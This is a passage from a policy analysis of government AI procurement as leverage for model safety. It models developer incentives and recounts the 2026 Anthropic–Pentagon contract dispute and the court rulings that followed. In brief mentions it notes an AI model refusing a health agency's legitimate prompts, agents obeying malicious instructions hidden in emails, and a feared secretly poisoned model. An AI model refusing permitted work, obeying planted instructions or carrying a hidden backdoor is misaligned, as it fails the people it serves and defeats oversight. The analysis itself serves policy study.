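The deterrence formula from the audit example shows how accurate the audits would have to be. Suppose the contract is worth $100 million, and holding back an internal model for a month of testing costs the developer $60 million in slower research. To deter the developer from hiding the model, auditors would have to be over 60 percentage points more likely to accuse a violator than an honest firm. For a condition that costs $5 million, such as listing the models that helped to build the product, just over 5 points would be enough.

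The US government has shown it is willing to make contracts depend on a firm's wider conduct. A national security memorandum issued within days of the June order directs defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. According to Tillipman, this includes contracts under which such a company is only a subcontractor. The same wording could make a supplier's treatment of its unreleased models a reason to end its contracts, although the current policies aren't safety tests of the kind considered here.

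Ending a contract is an awkward penalty when the delivered agent passes its tests but the developer's internal model fails. Dropping an agent that had itself failed would protect the department, but here the department would lose a working product and the internal model would remain just as dangerous. Developers may reasonably doubt that officials would end the contract. A smaller penalty, such as withholding a tenth of each payment until the developer fixes the fault, would be easier to impose because the department could keep its agent.

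## How much bargaining power governments have over AI developers

Developers have the most reason to refuse the purchase conditions that would most change how they train their models. A government's power to get a developer to accept these conditions depends on how much the government's business is worth to the developer and what alternatives the developer has.

### Three choices for a developer

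A developer can meet a government's condition in all its models at cost C, build a separate version for the government at cost K, or refuse. If G is the profit from the government business, including profit from any other sales that come from being known as a government supplier, the three choices are worth G − C, G − K and zero.

Suppose meeting the condition in all its models would cost the developer $300 million, mostly through delayed releases, but meeting it only in a government version would cost $30 million. The table shows how the developer responds to a small contract and a large one.

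| | All models (G − C) | Separate version (G − K) | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G is $200 million | −$100 million | $170 million | 0 | Separate version |
| G is $1 billion | $700 million | $970 million | 0 | Separate version |
| G is $200 million, and the contract forbids a separate version | −$100 million | Not allowed | 0 | Refuse |
| G is $1 billion, and the contract forbids a separate version | $700 million | Not allowed | 0 | All models |

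Even the billion-dollar contract gets the government only a separate version. Raising G can make it worthwhile for a developer to take part, but it can't make the developer prefer covering every model to building a separate version, because it adds the same amount to both choices. To get every model covered, C has to be smaller than K, or the contract has to rule out a separate version. The government could also pay a bonus for covering every model, which would have to exceed C − K ($270 million in this example).

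K also depends on how often the model changes. If the developer updated its model every month and spent $30 million each time adapting the government version, K would be $360 million a year, and it would be cheaper to meet the condition everywhere. A government can raise K by insisting on each new model as soon as commercial customers get it. If it accepts a year-old version, the developer has to adapt only one model a year.

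Developers can also try to weaken the condition before accepting it. Tillipman observes that federal contractors rarely walk away from the government but usually "fight over the terms." A government that starts with a demanding condition may therefore keep its supplier but end up with one that requires very little of the supplier.

### What government business is worth

Anthropic gets less than 1 percent of its annual revenue from contracts with government agencies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Court filings in the company's dispute with the Pentagon show that its head of public sector expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.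 That figure included over $150 million from existing and expected Defense Department contracts.

Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share-offering documents. That is about $183 million a day, so $500 million is less than three days' revenue.

G is profit, which is smaller than revenue. At Anthropic's adjusted operating margin of 11 percent in that quarter, $500 million of sales would yield $55 million in profit. The profit margin on additional sales is probably higher than average, because the developer has to train the model anyway. If half of that revenue were profit, G would be $250 million before counting reputation.

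This is enough to pay for testing but not for much delay. If each of the draft profile's 17,000 runs cost $10, the test would cost $170,000. If releasing a model a month late cost Anthropic a tenth of one month's revenue, it would lose about $560 million, more than it expected to sell to the public sector in the whole year.

Training costs are also large compared with government purchases. Anthropic's chief executive said in 2024 that models then in training cost about $1 billion each. According to Mowshowitz, the company has since committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A government that spends $500 million a year helps cover those costs, but Anthropic can train its next model without that money.

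Mowshowitz's reading of the filing also suggests that Anthropic would accept some conditions more readily than others. The company will accept outside evaluators working inside it, but thinks other measures to slow AI development have to apply to the whole industry. It also says it will fall behind its rivals if it can't use AI to speed up its own research. Anthropic might therefore readily agree to give evaluators access, while a limit on its use of internal models could cost it more than any government contract is worth.

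Large private customers probably have more leverage than the government. Sacra, a site that researches companies for investors, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In the third quarter, they provided 21 percent, or about $3.5 billion, an average of $700 million each. That quarterly average is more than Anthropic expected from the whole public sector in a year.

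The Pentagon's AI contracts also guarantee less money than their headline values. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it committed only about $2 million to OpenAI at signing. The value of such a contract to a developer therefore depends on how much of the remaining money it expects to receive.

### Reputation and other sales

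Government business can be worth more to a developer than the agencies pay. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", although only hundreds of millions of that came from work for the Defense Department. Some of the rest came from defence contractors, and the company thought it could lose between half and all of its revenue from them.

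Commercial customers also became nervous. Anthropic said the dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million in total with financial institutions. One financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million, and more than 100 business customers asked what the dispute meant for them.

These figures come from a company asking a court to stop the government, so it had a reason to make the damage sound large. They also describe the effects of a government publicly labeling a supplier a security risk. If a developer declined a purchase with safety conditions, its other customers might not notice. So the reputational part of G could be several times the direct profit when the government blacklists a firm, and close to zero when the firm loses an ordinary sale.

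The government also has powers that don't come from buying. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June 2026, and that the company disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. The department later lifted the restrictions. A purchase worth less than 1 percent of revenue would not normally persuade a company to withdraw its best models from everyone. If developers accept safety conditions because they fear other government action, the purchase itself is only a small part of the reason.

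### Almost free to the government

The GSA's OneGov programme negotiates prices for the whole federal government, and its first AI deals cost agencies almost nothing. The Korean news report *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026) describes a price war in which Google and xAI cut their prices to between $0.42 and $0.47, and Microsoft gave away its Copilot assistant for a year. Three of the developers have since replaced or extended their offers. The table draws on *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026), *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026), FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) and *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026).

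| Developer | First offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | Half price for model use until the end of 2028, with no platform fee and no minimum spending |
| Anthropic | $1 per user | 40 percent off model use, with no minimum purchase |
| Google | $0.47 per agency for a year | Another extension in November 2026 |

A developer that charges the government a dollar loses almost no revenue by refusing a condition. But it is also giving up a lot of money to get the government as a customer, which suggests it expects the relationship to be valuable. OpenAI said that more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT under its existing agreements, and its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* gives the normal licence fee as $15 per user per month. At that price, a million users would bring in $180 million a year, compared with roughly $13 billion OpenAI reportedly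 earned in 2025.

Developers may have offered low prices in the hope that civil servants would come to depend on their products, or that familiarity would win them larger contracts later. The government could have asked for something other than a low price. GSA says its AI deals saved $1.4 billion for about 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. If those savings are measured against ordinary prices, the discount was worth far more than most safety tests would cost. Some developers might have preferred to charge more and accept a safety condition.

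The newer deals are almost the opposite of a purchase commitment. OpenAI has promised its discount for more than two years, but agencies haven't committed to buying anything. They are free to leave, so OpenAI has no guaranteed sales to offset the cost of safer training.

### Separate government versions

Several developers already have products for governments. Google sells Gemini for Government, and OpenAI offers its models in computing environments with federal security authorisation. Anthropic announced a similar product in *Claude for Government is now generally available*.

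A separate government platform can run the same model as a commercial product. Anthropic's government platform carries Fable 5.1, which was also a commercial model, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). The company can change the platform's access controls, logs or filters without changing the model that everyone else uses. K is therefore small for a condition that concerns only those features, since the developer has already paid for the platform.

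Changing how the model behaves would be harder to confine to one customer, because the developer would have to train a variant, test it and repeat the work for each new release. But this isn't prohibitively expensive. In 2025 Anthropic announced models for national security agencies that refuse less often when working with classified material. A developer could presumably also make a model more cautious for an important customer.

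A government that wants changes in every model should assume that the developer could supply it with a separate version unless the contract forbids this. It could ask for evidence that commercial customers use the version it tests, and check by running a few hundred of its test tasks through an ordinary commercial account.

### When public buying changed a wider market

Governments have sometimes changed a whole market as buyers, but their share of it is a poor guide to when this happens.

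| Purchase | Government's share | What happened in the wider market |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits for missiles and spacecraft, 1960s | All US output in 1962, falling to about 37 percent in 1968 | The average price fell from about $50 to just over $2, and commercial use grew quickly |
| About 5,000 Ford cars with driver's airbags, mid-1980s | Fewer than one in 2,000 new US cars | Ford soon offered the airbags to other buyers, and they later became standard |
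| Energy Star computers, from 1993 | The largest single buyer, but a small part of the market | Low-power idle modes became common |
| Accessible software under Section 508 | A large buyer, but a minority of sales | Vendors built accessibility into their ordinary products |
| Software in the Ada programming language, 1980s and 1990s | Dominant in weapons software, small in software overall | Most commercial programmers used other languages, and the Pentagon dropped the mandate in 1997 |

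Integrated circuits are the clearest example of a government creating a market, but a poor analogy for frontier models. Chip makers had almost no customers besides the government at first, so they could hardly refuse its terms. The government also wanted smaller and more reliable electronics, as later customers did, so early manufacturers could use the same factories and skills for both.

The airbag order is more encouraging because it was so small. It gave Ford experience making and servicing airbags, and gave the public evidence that they worked. But carmakers also knew that regulation was coming. In 1984 the transport department had ordered them to start fitting either airbags or automatic seat belts, and Congress later required airbags. The federal order may have helped airbags spread, but no one can say how far they would have spread without those rules.

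Energy Star succeeded largely because the cost of compliance was low. A computer had to drop to 30 watts or less when idle, and manufacturers could achieve this with modest changes to parts and software. They then had little reason to keep making less efficient computers for buyers outside government. The label also helped sell computers to private buyers, and these extra sales offset some of the cost.

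Under Section 508, a separate federal product line would have cost vendors more than making their ordinary products accessible. Other buyers copied the federal requirement without joining any government contract, which increased the reward for complying.

K was low for Ada, the programming language the Pentagon wanted to replace the hundreds its contractors used. Experts thought Ada was good for reliable software, but commercial customers mostly didn't care which language a program used, as long as it worked. Contractors could employ Ada programmers on military projects and use other languages elsewhere. Many military projects also got waivers from using Ada. The Orange Book's higher security levels similarly found few commercial customers.

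AI safety conditions in government contracts could spread to commercial products or stay confined to government versions. Business customers already want agents that don't delete their files or obey malicious instructions hidden in emails, so a government requirement for either could spread much as accessibility did. Private customers have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a developer would have more reason to limit that testing to the government version or refuse to do it.

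These five cases are famous partly because their results were clear, so they can't show how often a purchasing rule changes a market. Presumably many other rules changed nothing outside the government and were forgotten.

### When the buyer cannot leave

The Pentagon accounts for a much larger share of weapons purchases than any government does of AI purchases, yet it often struggles to impose terms on its contractors. In 2022 it reported that the number of large aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five. With so few suppliers, it may have to wait years for a replacement if it rejects one.

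A buyer can also become dependent on a supplier after choosing it, as the Pentagon did with the F-35 fighter. The Pentagon didn't secure all the technical data it would need to maintain the aircraft itself or let other firms compete for the work. GAO has repeatedly reported that this leaves the Pentagon reliant on Lockheed Martin and the engine maker. The fleet will cost more than $1 trillion to operate and maintain over its life, so by the time the government wanted better terms, much of that spending depended on suppliers it couldn't replace.

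A sole supplier can overcharge the government even for small parts. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined 47 spare parts from TransDigm, which was often the only supplier, and found excessive profits on 46 of them. The company refunded $16.1 million.

The three-choice model leaves this out because it assumes that a developer that refuses gets nothing. Let g be the chance that the government gives in and buys anyway. If the contract forbids a separate version, refusing is then worth g × G, and the developer accepts only if

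(1 − g) × G > C.

In the last row of the earlier table, G was $1 billion and C was $300 million, so the developer complied. If it thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the government will give in (g = 0.75), the left side falls to $250 million, which is less than C, and the developer refuses. For a buyer with no alternative, g is close to 1, so even a huge contract gives it very little leverage.

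Buyers should find it far easier to replace an AI model than a fighter aircraft, because most frontier models accept instructions in plain language and several developers sell similar products. In its court filings, Anthropic said that a partner had replaced Claude with a rival model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, ending the prospect of more than $100 million in revenue.

But switching gets harder as agencies build their work around a model. Staff learn how it behaves, programmers write instructions that suit it, and security officials approve it for particular networks. OpenAI's OneGov agreement includes training and help integrating its products, which are useful to agencies but also make it harder to leave. A GSA official described charging for use as "the next logical step" now that agencies are integrating AI into their regular operations. By the time agencies are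 charged for use, they may have fewer practical alternatives than they did when they paid a dollar.

The F-35 program suggests that an AI contract should give the department ownership, from the start, of its instructions, test results, logs and any data it uses to adapt the model, in a form that other suppliers can use. The department could also keep a second model approved and run a small share of its work on that model. If a second supplier costs $5 million a year and reduces g from 75 to 25 percent, the most the department could get a developer to spend on safety through a $1 billion contract rises from $250 million to $750 million.

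An alternative supplier also has to meet the government's safety condition. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had models that met a 5 percent limit on cheating in Gray Swan's tests. A department that insists on that limit still depends on those two companies, even if it can move all its work in a weekend.

### When customers' demand makes a model safer

Customers may want a safer model without the developer doing anything about it, because they can add safeguards of their own. Tsoy's model of the AI market, with one provider and several competing firms as customers, shows how this happens. The provider trains the model on n units of safety data, and each firm adds k units for its own copy. The part of a firm's accident costs that safety training can reduce is proportional to

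b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β.

The parameter b measures how much accidents cost the firm, and β measures how quickly extra data reduces accidents. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a firm than the firm's own data.

If the firms still do some of their own safety training, an increase in b makes them do more of it but doesn't change the provider's investment, so each firm's copy gets safer while the underlying model stays the same. The same could happen if a government responds to its worries by adding monitoring and approval steps for its own staff.

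If the provider does so much safety training that the firms do none, higher accident costs do make it invest more, but the effect is limited. If β and ρ are both one half, doubling b leads the provider to use about 74 percent more safety data (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74), which reduces avoidable accidents by only about 13 percent. A government is therefore unlikely to get a tenfold reduction in accidents just by doubling the weight it places on them.

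The effect of subsidies similarly depends on who does the training. While firms still train their own copies, paying the provider to do more training leads the firms to do less, and the total level of safety doesn't change. Paying the firms does raise it. Once the provider does all the training, only payments to the provider have an effect. A government that pays a developer for safety should therefore make sure its own departments don't relax their safeguards in response.

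In the same model, the provider invests more in safety when it has more bargaining power over fees, because it then keeps more of the value that a safer AI model creates. A government that uses all its leverage to get a low price may therefore weaken the developer's incentive to invest in safety. At $1 per agency, for example, a developer earns the same amount whether or not its AI model is safe, apart from any effect on later sales.

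Having more customers also helps, because one round of training makes the AI model safer for all of them. A common standard that banks, hospitals and agencies all ask for would have this advantage. But Tsoy assumes a single provider and customers that compete with each other, which government departments don't. If several providers competed, a customer that wanted more safety could move to a safer rival, which could give its demand more influence than it has in Tsoy's model.

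### Buying together

Several governments could make G larger by combining their orders. Something similar has already happened within the United States, where OpenAI extended its OneGov offer to state, local and tribal governments, so it could cover about 23 million public employees. These governments have so far pooled their demand to get a discount, and they could also attach a shared safety test to the offer.

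Suppose ten governments each offer a developer $60 million in profit, while C is still $300 million and a separate version still costs $30 million. If each government negotiates alone and forbids a separate version, the developer refuses them all, because no single contract covers C. If they make one joint offer on the same terms, G is $600 million, which exceeds C, so the developer accepts.

Pooling can also backfire if the governments allow a separate version, because it makes that version cheaper to build when they wanted to make it less attractive. Ten different requirements might force the developer to build ten versions for $300 million, as much as it would cost to change every model. With a common requirement, the developer can build one version for $30 million and sell it to all ten governments.

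Even a large group of governments buying jointly would have limited bargaining power. If joint buying raised Anthropic's public-sector revenue from $500 million to $2.5 billion a year, that would still be less than 4 percent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. On average, its five largest private customers each spend more than that. The governments might gain more bargaining power by persuading a few such customers to adopt the same test than by recruiting another ten governments.

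A pool also has to stop its members from making their own deals. A developer could offer one government a discount or early access to a new model in return for dropping the condition, and the others would lose some of their leverage. The European Union bought Covid-19 vaccines jointly for its member states, but Hungary bought Russian and Chinese vaccines separately. Leaving an AI pool could be even more tempting, because a government that left would still benefit if the others made every model safer.

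Most of the leading closed models come from American companies, so a pool of governments without the United States would be threatening to stop buying products that its members can't easily replace. They could run open-weight models on their own computers, but the best of these are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed models. Some governments would consider using Chinese models a worse risk than the one they were trying to avoid. A pool that includes the United States would have more alternatives and more money, but the other members would have to accept whatever safety conditions the US government was willing to support.

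## Whether governments will ask for safety

A large budget does little for safety unless the agency that controls it values safety enough to accept a higher price, a later delivery or a less capable model.

Suppose a safer office agent costs a department $40 million a year more than the best alternative, $10 million in higher prices and $30 million in slower work. It saves the department $25 million in lost files and repeated work, and spares people outside the department $60 million of harm. The total benefit of $85 million easily justifies the cost. But if w is the weight the department gives to a dollar of harm to outsiders, it will choose the safer agent only if

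25 + 60w > 40,

which means that w has to be above 0.25. A department that counts outsiders' losses at ten cents in the dollar falls $9 million short and buys the other agent.

### Three things an agency may want

Officials who say they want a safe or trustworthy model may mean quite different things.

| What the agency wants | Example | Why it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| A model that works reliably for the agency | The agent doesn't delete records that staff need | The agency suffers the loss itself |
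| A model that doesn't harm outsiders | The agent doesn't leak a citizen's address or help anyone make a weapon | Law, public pressure or conscience |
| A model that obeys the agency without limits set by the vendor | The agent carries out any lawful request | No supplier can refuse at a bad moment |

Most of the forbidden actions in the draft profile for an office agent, such as altering protected records and disabling logs, would hurt the department that bought the agent, so a department might ask for the profile out of self-interest. It has much less reason to pay for a low rate of failures that mostly hurt people outside the department.

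Protecting outsiders can also conflict directly with obeying the agency. An agency loses little from a limit that stops criminals from misusing a model, but a limit on what the agency itself may do to other people could rule out something it wants to do. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about two such limits on the Pentagon.

### The contract and the two limits

The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to expand the Pentagon's use of AI.

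Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were promises about how the buyer would use the model, not safety properties of the model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts.

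In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law wasn't written with the surveillance AI makes possible in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

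On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government didn't dispute, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department.

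Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

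### The order to stop using Claude

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic.

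Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies also cut off access. GSA suspended Claude on its AI platform.

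According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department described a narrower ban in court. It said defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

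### Two courts

In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) explains that the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. The company therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in California and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Temporarily blocks the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation under a 2010 law on sensitive defence systems |
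| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| 27 August | California | Rules for Anthropic on most claims and grants a permanent injunction |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, which came after the announcements by Trump and Hegseth. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government had stopped relying on that claim by the time of the ruling, because the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Lin concluded that officials had punished the company for criticising them. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another AI vendor.

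The D.C. Circuit saw the matter differently in April. It acknowledged "novel and difficult questions", according to the order's text on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). But the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that the court weighed what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military technology in wartime.

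In September the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the central difference from Lin's ruling is that the majority traced the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech.

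Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026).

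On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon therefore still appears able to keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law. The California ruling was still in force in late September, although Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) had reported that the government was expected to appeal. Civilian agencies can buy Claude, and GSA has since negotiated new discounts on it.

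### What the two sides were worried about

The Pentagon's strongest practical concern was that a supplier might interfere at a critical moment. Michael's memo said that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said this referred to a meeting on 4 December, where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to having to phone a company during an attack.

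The government also pointed to two incidents. In one, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. In the other, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem. The second incident is a small example of how safeguards written for the public can obstruct an agency with a good reason to ask, but it is weak evidence of sabotage.

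After dropping its claim about interference during an operation, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version of Claude. Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before deployment. That reply is incomplete, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If officials were seriously worried about hidden behaviour, they had good reason to test every supplier's models more strictly, including those from suppliers that had accepted all lawful uses.

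Anthropic's two limits, on autonomous warfare and surveillance, also rested on different kinds of argument. Its case against autonomous warfare was largely that the model wasn't reliable enough, which the Pentagon could test. The two sides could have agreed to lift that limit if Claude passed a demanding trial. No test could settle the surveillance question in the same way, because a model that is better at monitoring people is more dangerous to them, which strengthens the case for a limit.

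A Pentagon spokesman said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a Fox News report carried by radio station WFMD. If that was true, the limits would have restricted its ordinary operations little. The two sides were mainly arguing over who could decide what happened when circumstances or officials changed.

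### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract permitted all lawful purposes but barred the Pentagon from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work earlier that week.

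OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on the government's own rules, so if the Pentagon relaxed its policy on human control, the contract would allow more. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even if the policy changed. In a memo to staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

That was a competitor's judgement, made during a dispute, and OpenAI's approach had one advantage. OpenAI said it would run the models in the cloud and keep control of its own safety filters, which can block a request. Anthropic was relying on a written promise and couldn't see whether the Pentagon kept it. Which arrangement would restrain the Pentagon more depends on what the filters block and whether OpenAI would keep them in place under pressure, neither of which is public.

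### A buyer willing to walk away

The Pentagon disliked a vendor's contract terms enough that it was willing to give up a model its own secretary had praised. This suggests that agencies don't always insist on the most capable model. Enforcing a safety condition would take the same willingness to give up a capable model, but the Pentagon was acting to remove a vendor's limits.

Removing a limit is also much easier than adding a safety requirement, so an agency that is only mildly interested in both will get the limit removed and not the requirement added. A contract can remove limits with the words "all lawful uses", which need no test bank, auditor or retraining and leave the buyer to decide what they mean in practice. Requiring a rate of forbidden actions below one in 1,000 takes a long specification, thousands of test runs and a developer willing to spend money.

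Losing the agreement would have been a minor setback for Anthropic. Most of the pressure came from the full blacklisting, which threatened far more of its revenue because Hegseth had told defence contractors to stop using Anthropic too. Anthropic still didn't give up the two limits, so the episode doesn't show that a government can force a determined developer to change its terms.

The government's treatment of Anthropic may have had more effect on other companies. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment. But the contracts don't show how much that fear mattered, because by Hegseth's account the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

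The government's resolve also weakened when Anthropic had a better model to offer. In April the company announced Mythos, which had unusual cybersecurity abilities, and briefed senior officials on it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was soon deploying the model. A government that rejected an unsafe model would face the same temptation when the developer released a more capable one a few months later that also failed the test.

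### How purchasing rules changed

The Pentagon's position was only one of several that American buyers have taken in a short time. The table compares the main rules.

| Date | Rule | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Memo on buying AI from the White House budget office under President Biden | Testing, monitoring and incident reports, especially for AI that affects people's rights or safety |
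| April 2025 | Replacement memo under President Trump | Competition, government data and American-made AI |
| July 2025 | Executive order on "unbiased AI" | Truthfulness and ideological neutrality in language models |
| 2026 | Energy Department clause | The same principles, as a contract term |
| March 2026 | California executive order | Vendors' safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights |
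| June 2026 | National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) | Suppliers' conduct toward the administration's AI policies |

The 2024 memo came closest to requiring safety for the sake of people outside the contract. It told agencies to write risk management into contracts for AI that could affect, for example, someone's benefits or medical care. Its requirements applied to requests for bids issued from 23 March 2025, but the Trump administration replaced the memo on 3 April. Those 11 days were too short to show whether agencies would have enforced the requirements or what vendors would have charged.

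The replacement kept some safety requirements. A companion memo still required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. Those duties fall mainly on the agency, but it needs information from its vendor to carry them out, so some of them will probably end up in contracts. The new purchasing memo also pushed agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor. Its main purpose was to get better value, but having other vendors also makes it easier for an agency to reject a model that fails a safety test.

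The executive order of July 2025 went further, telling agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes historical accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty. Any agency would want this for its own work. The second is ideological neutrality, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that a model shouldn't favour. If an agency ends a contract because a vendor broke these terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor has to pay for removing the system.

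The Energy Department's clause extends these principles to subcontractors, and the accuracy term in GSA's clause is related to them. So the federal government has shown that it will use purchasing to influence how developers build models, including through penalties and terms that bind subcontractors, when an administration cares enough about the result. This administration cared mainly about bias as it defines it, and a later one could keep the contract language but change the definition.

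The NSPM-11 memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to drop companies whose conduct conflicts with the administration's AI policies. That might well include a developer that kept refusing military uses on safety grounds. The memorandum could also be used against a developer that hid dangerous test results, but only if those policies called for honest reporting.

California's order, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom, is closer to the 2024 federal memo. It directs state officials to develop certifications in which companies that want state business explain how they prevent specified harms to the public. It also provides for the state to make its own assessment when the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk. The certifications would be suppliers' own declarations, a method that has worked badly for the Pentagon in cybersecurity. The harms are mostly familiar ones,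 such as discrimination, and don't include an AI agent escaping its developer's control.

A developer selling to both California and the federal government may have to satisfy officials with different concerns. Training that it describes to California as a safeguard against discrimination could lead a federal agency to ask whether it has built ideology into the model. A careful developer could probably comply with both governments' requirements by documenting its tests and publishing the reasons for its choices. But it would have little reason to make expensive changes for either buyer if it expected the next election to reverse that buyer's requirements.

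### The same commitment with three buyers

A defence ministry, a health ministry and an independent fund would probably get different results from the imagined $500 million commitment, even if each had the same instruction to buy safer agents.

The defence ministry would write demanding reliability requirements, because it would want an agent that resists hidden instructions planted by an enemy and doesn't invent a target's location. It would be much less keen on limits that protect people from the ministry. In the earlier example, the safer agent cost the department $40 million and was worth $85 million in all. If the defence ministry also lost military uses it valued at $200 million a year, it would refuse the safer agent even if it counted outsiders' losses in full. It would probably ask for a waiver or choose a test that covered only office work.

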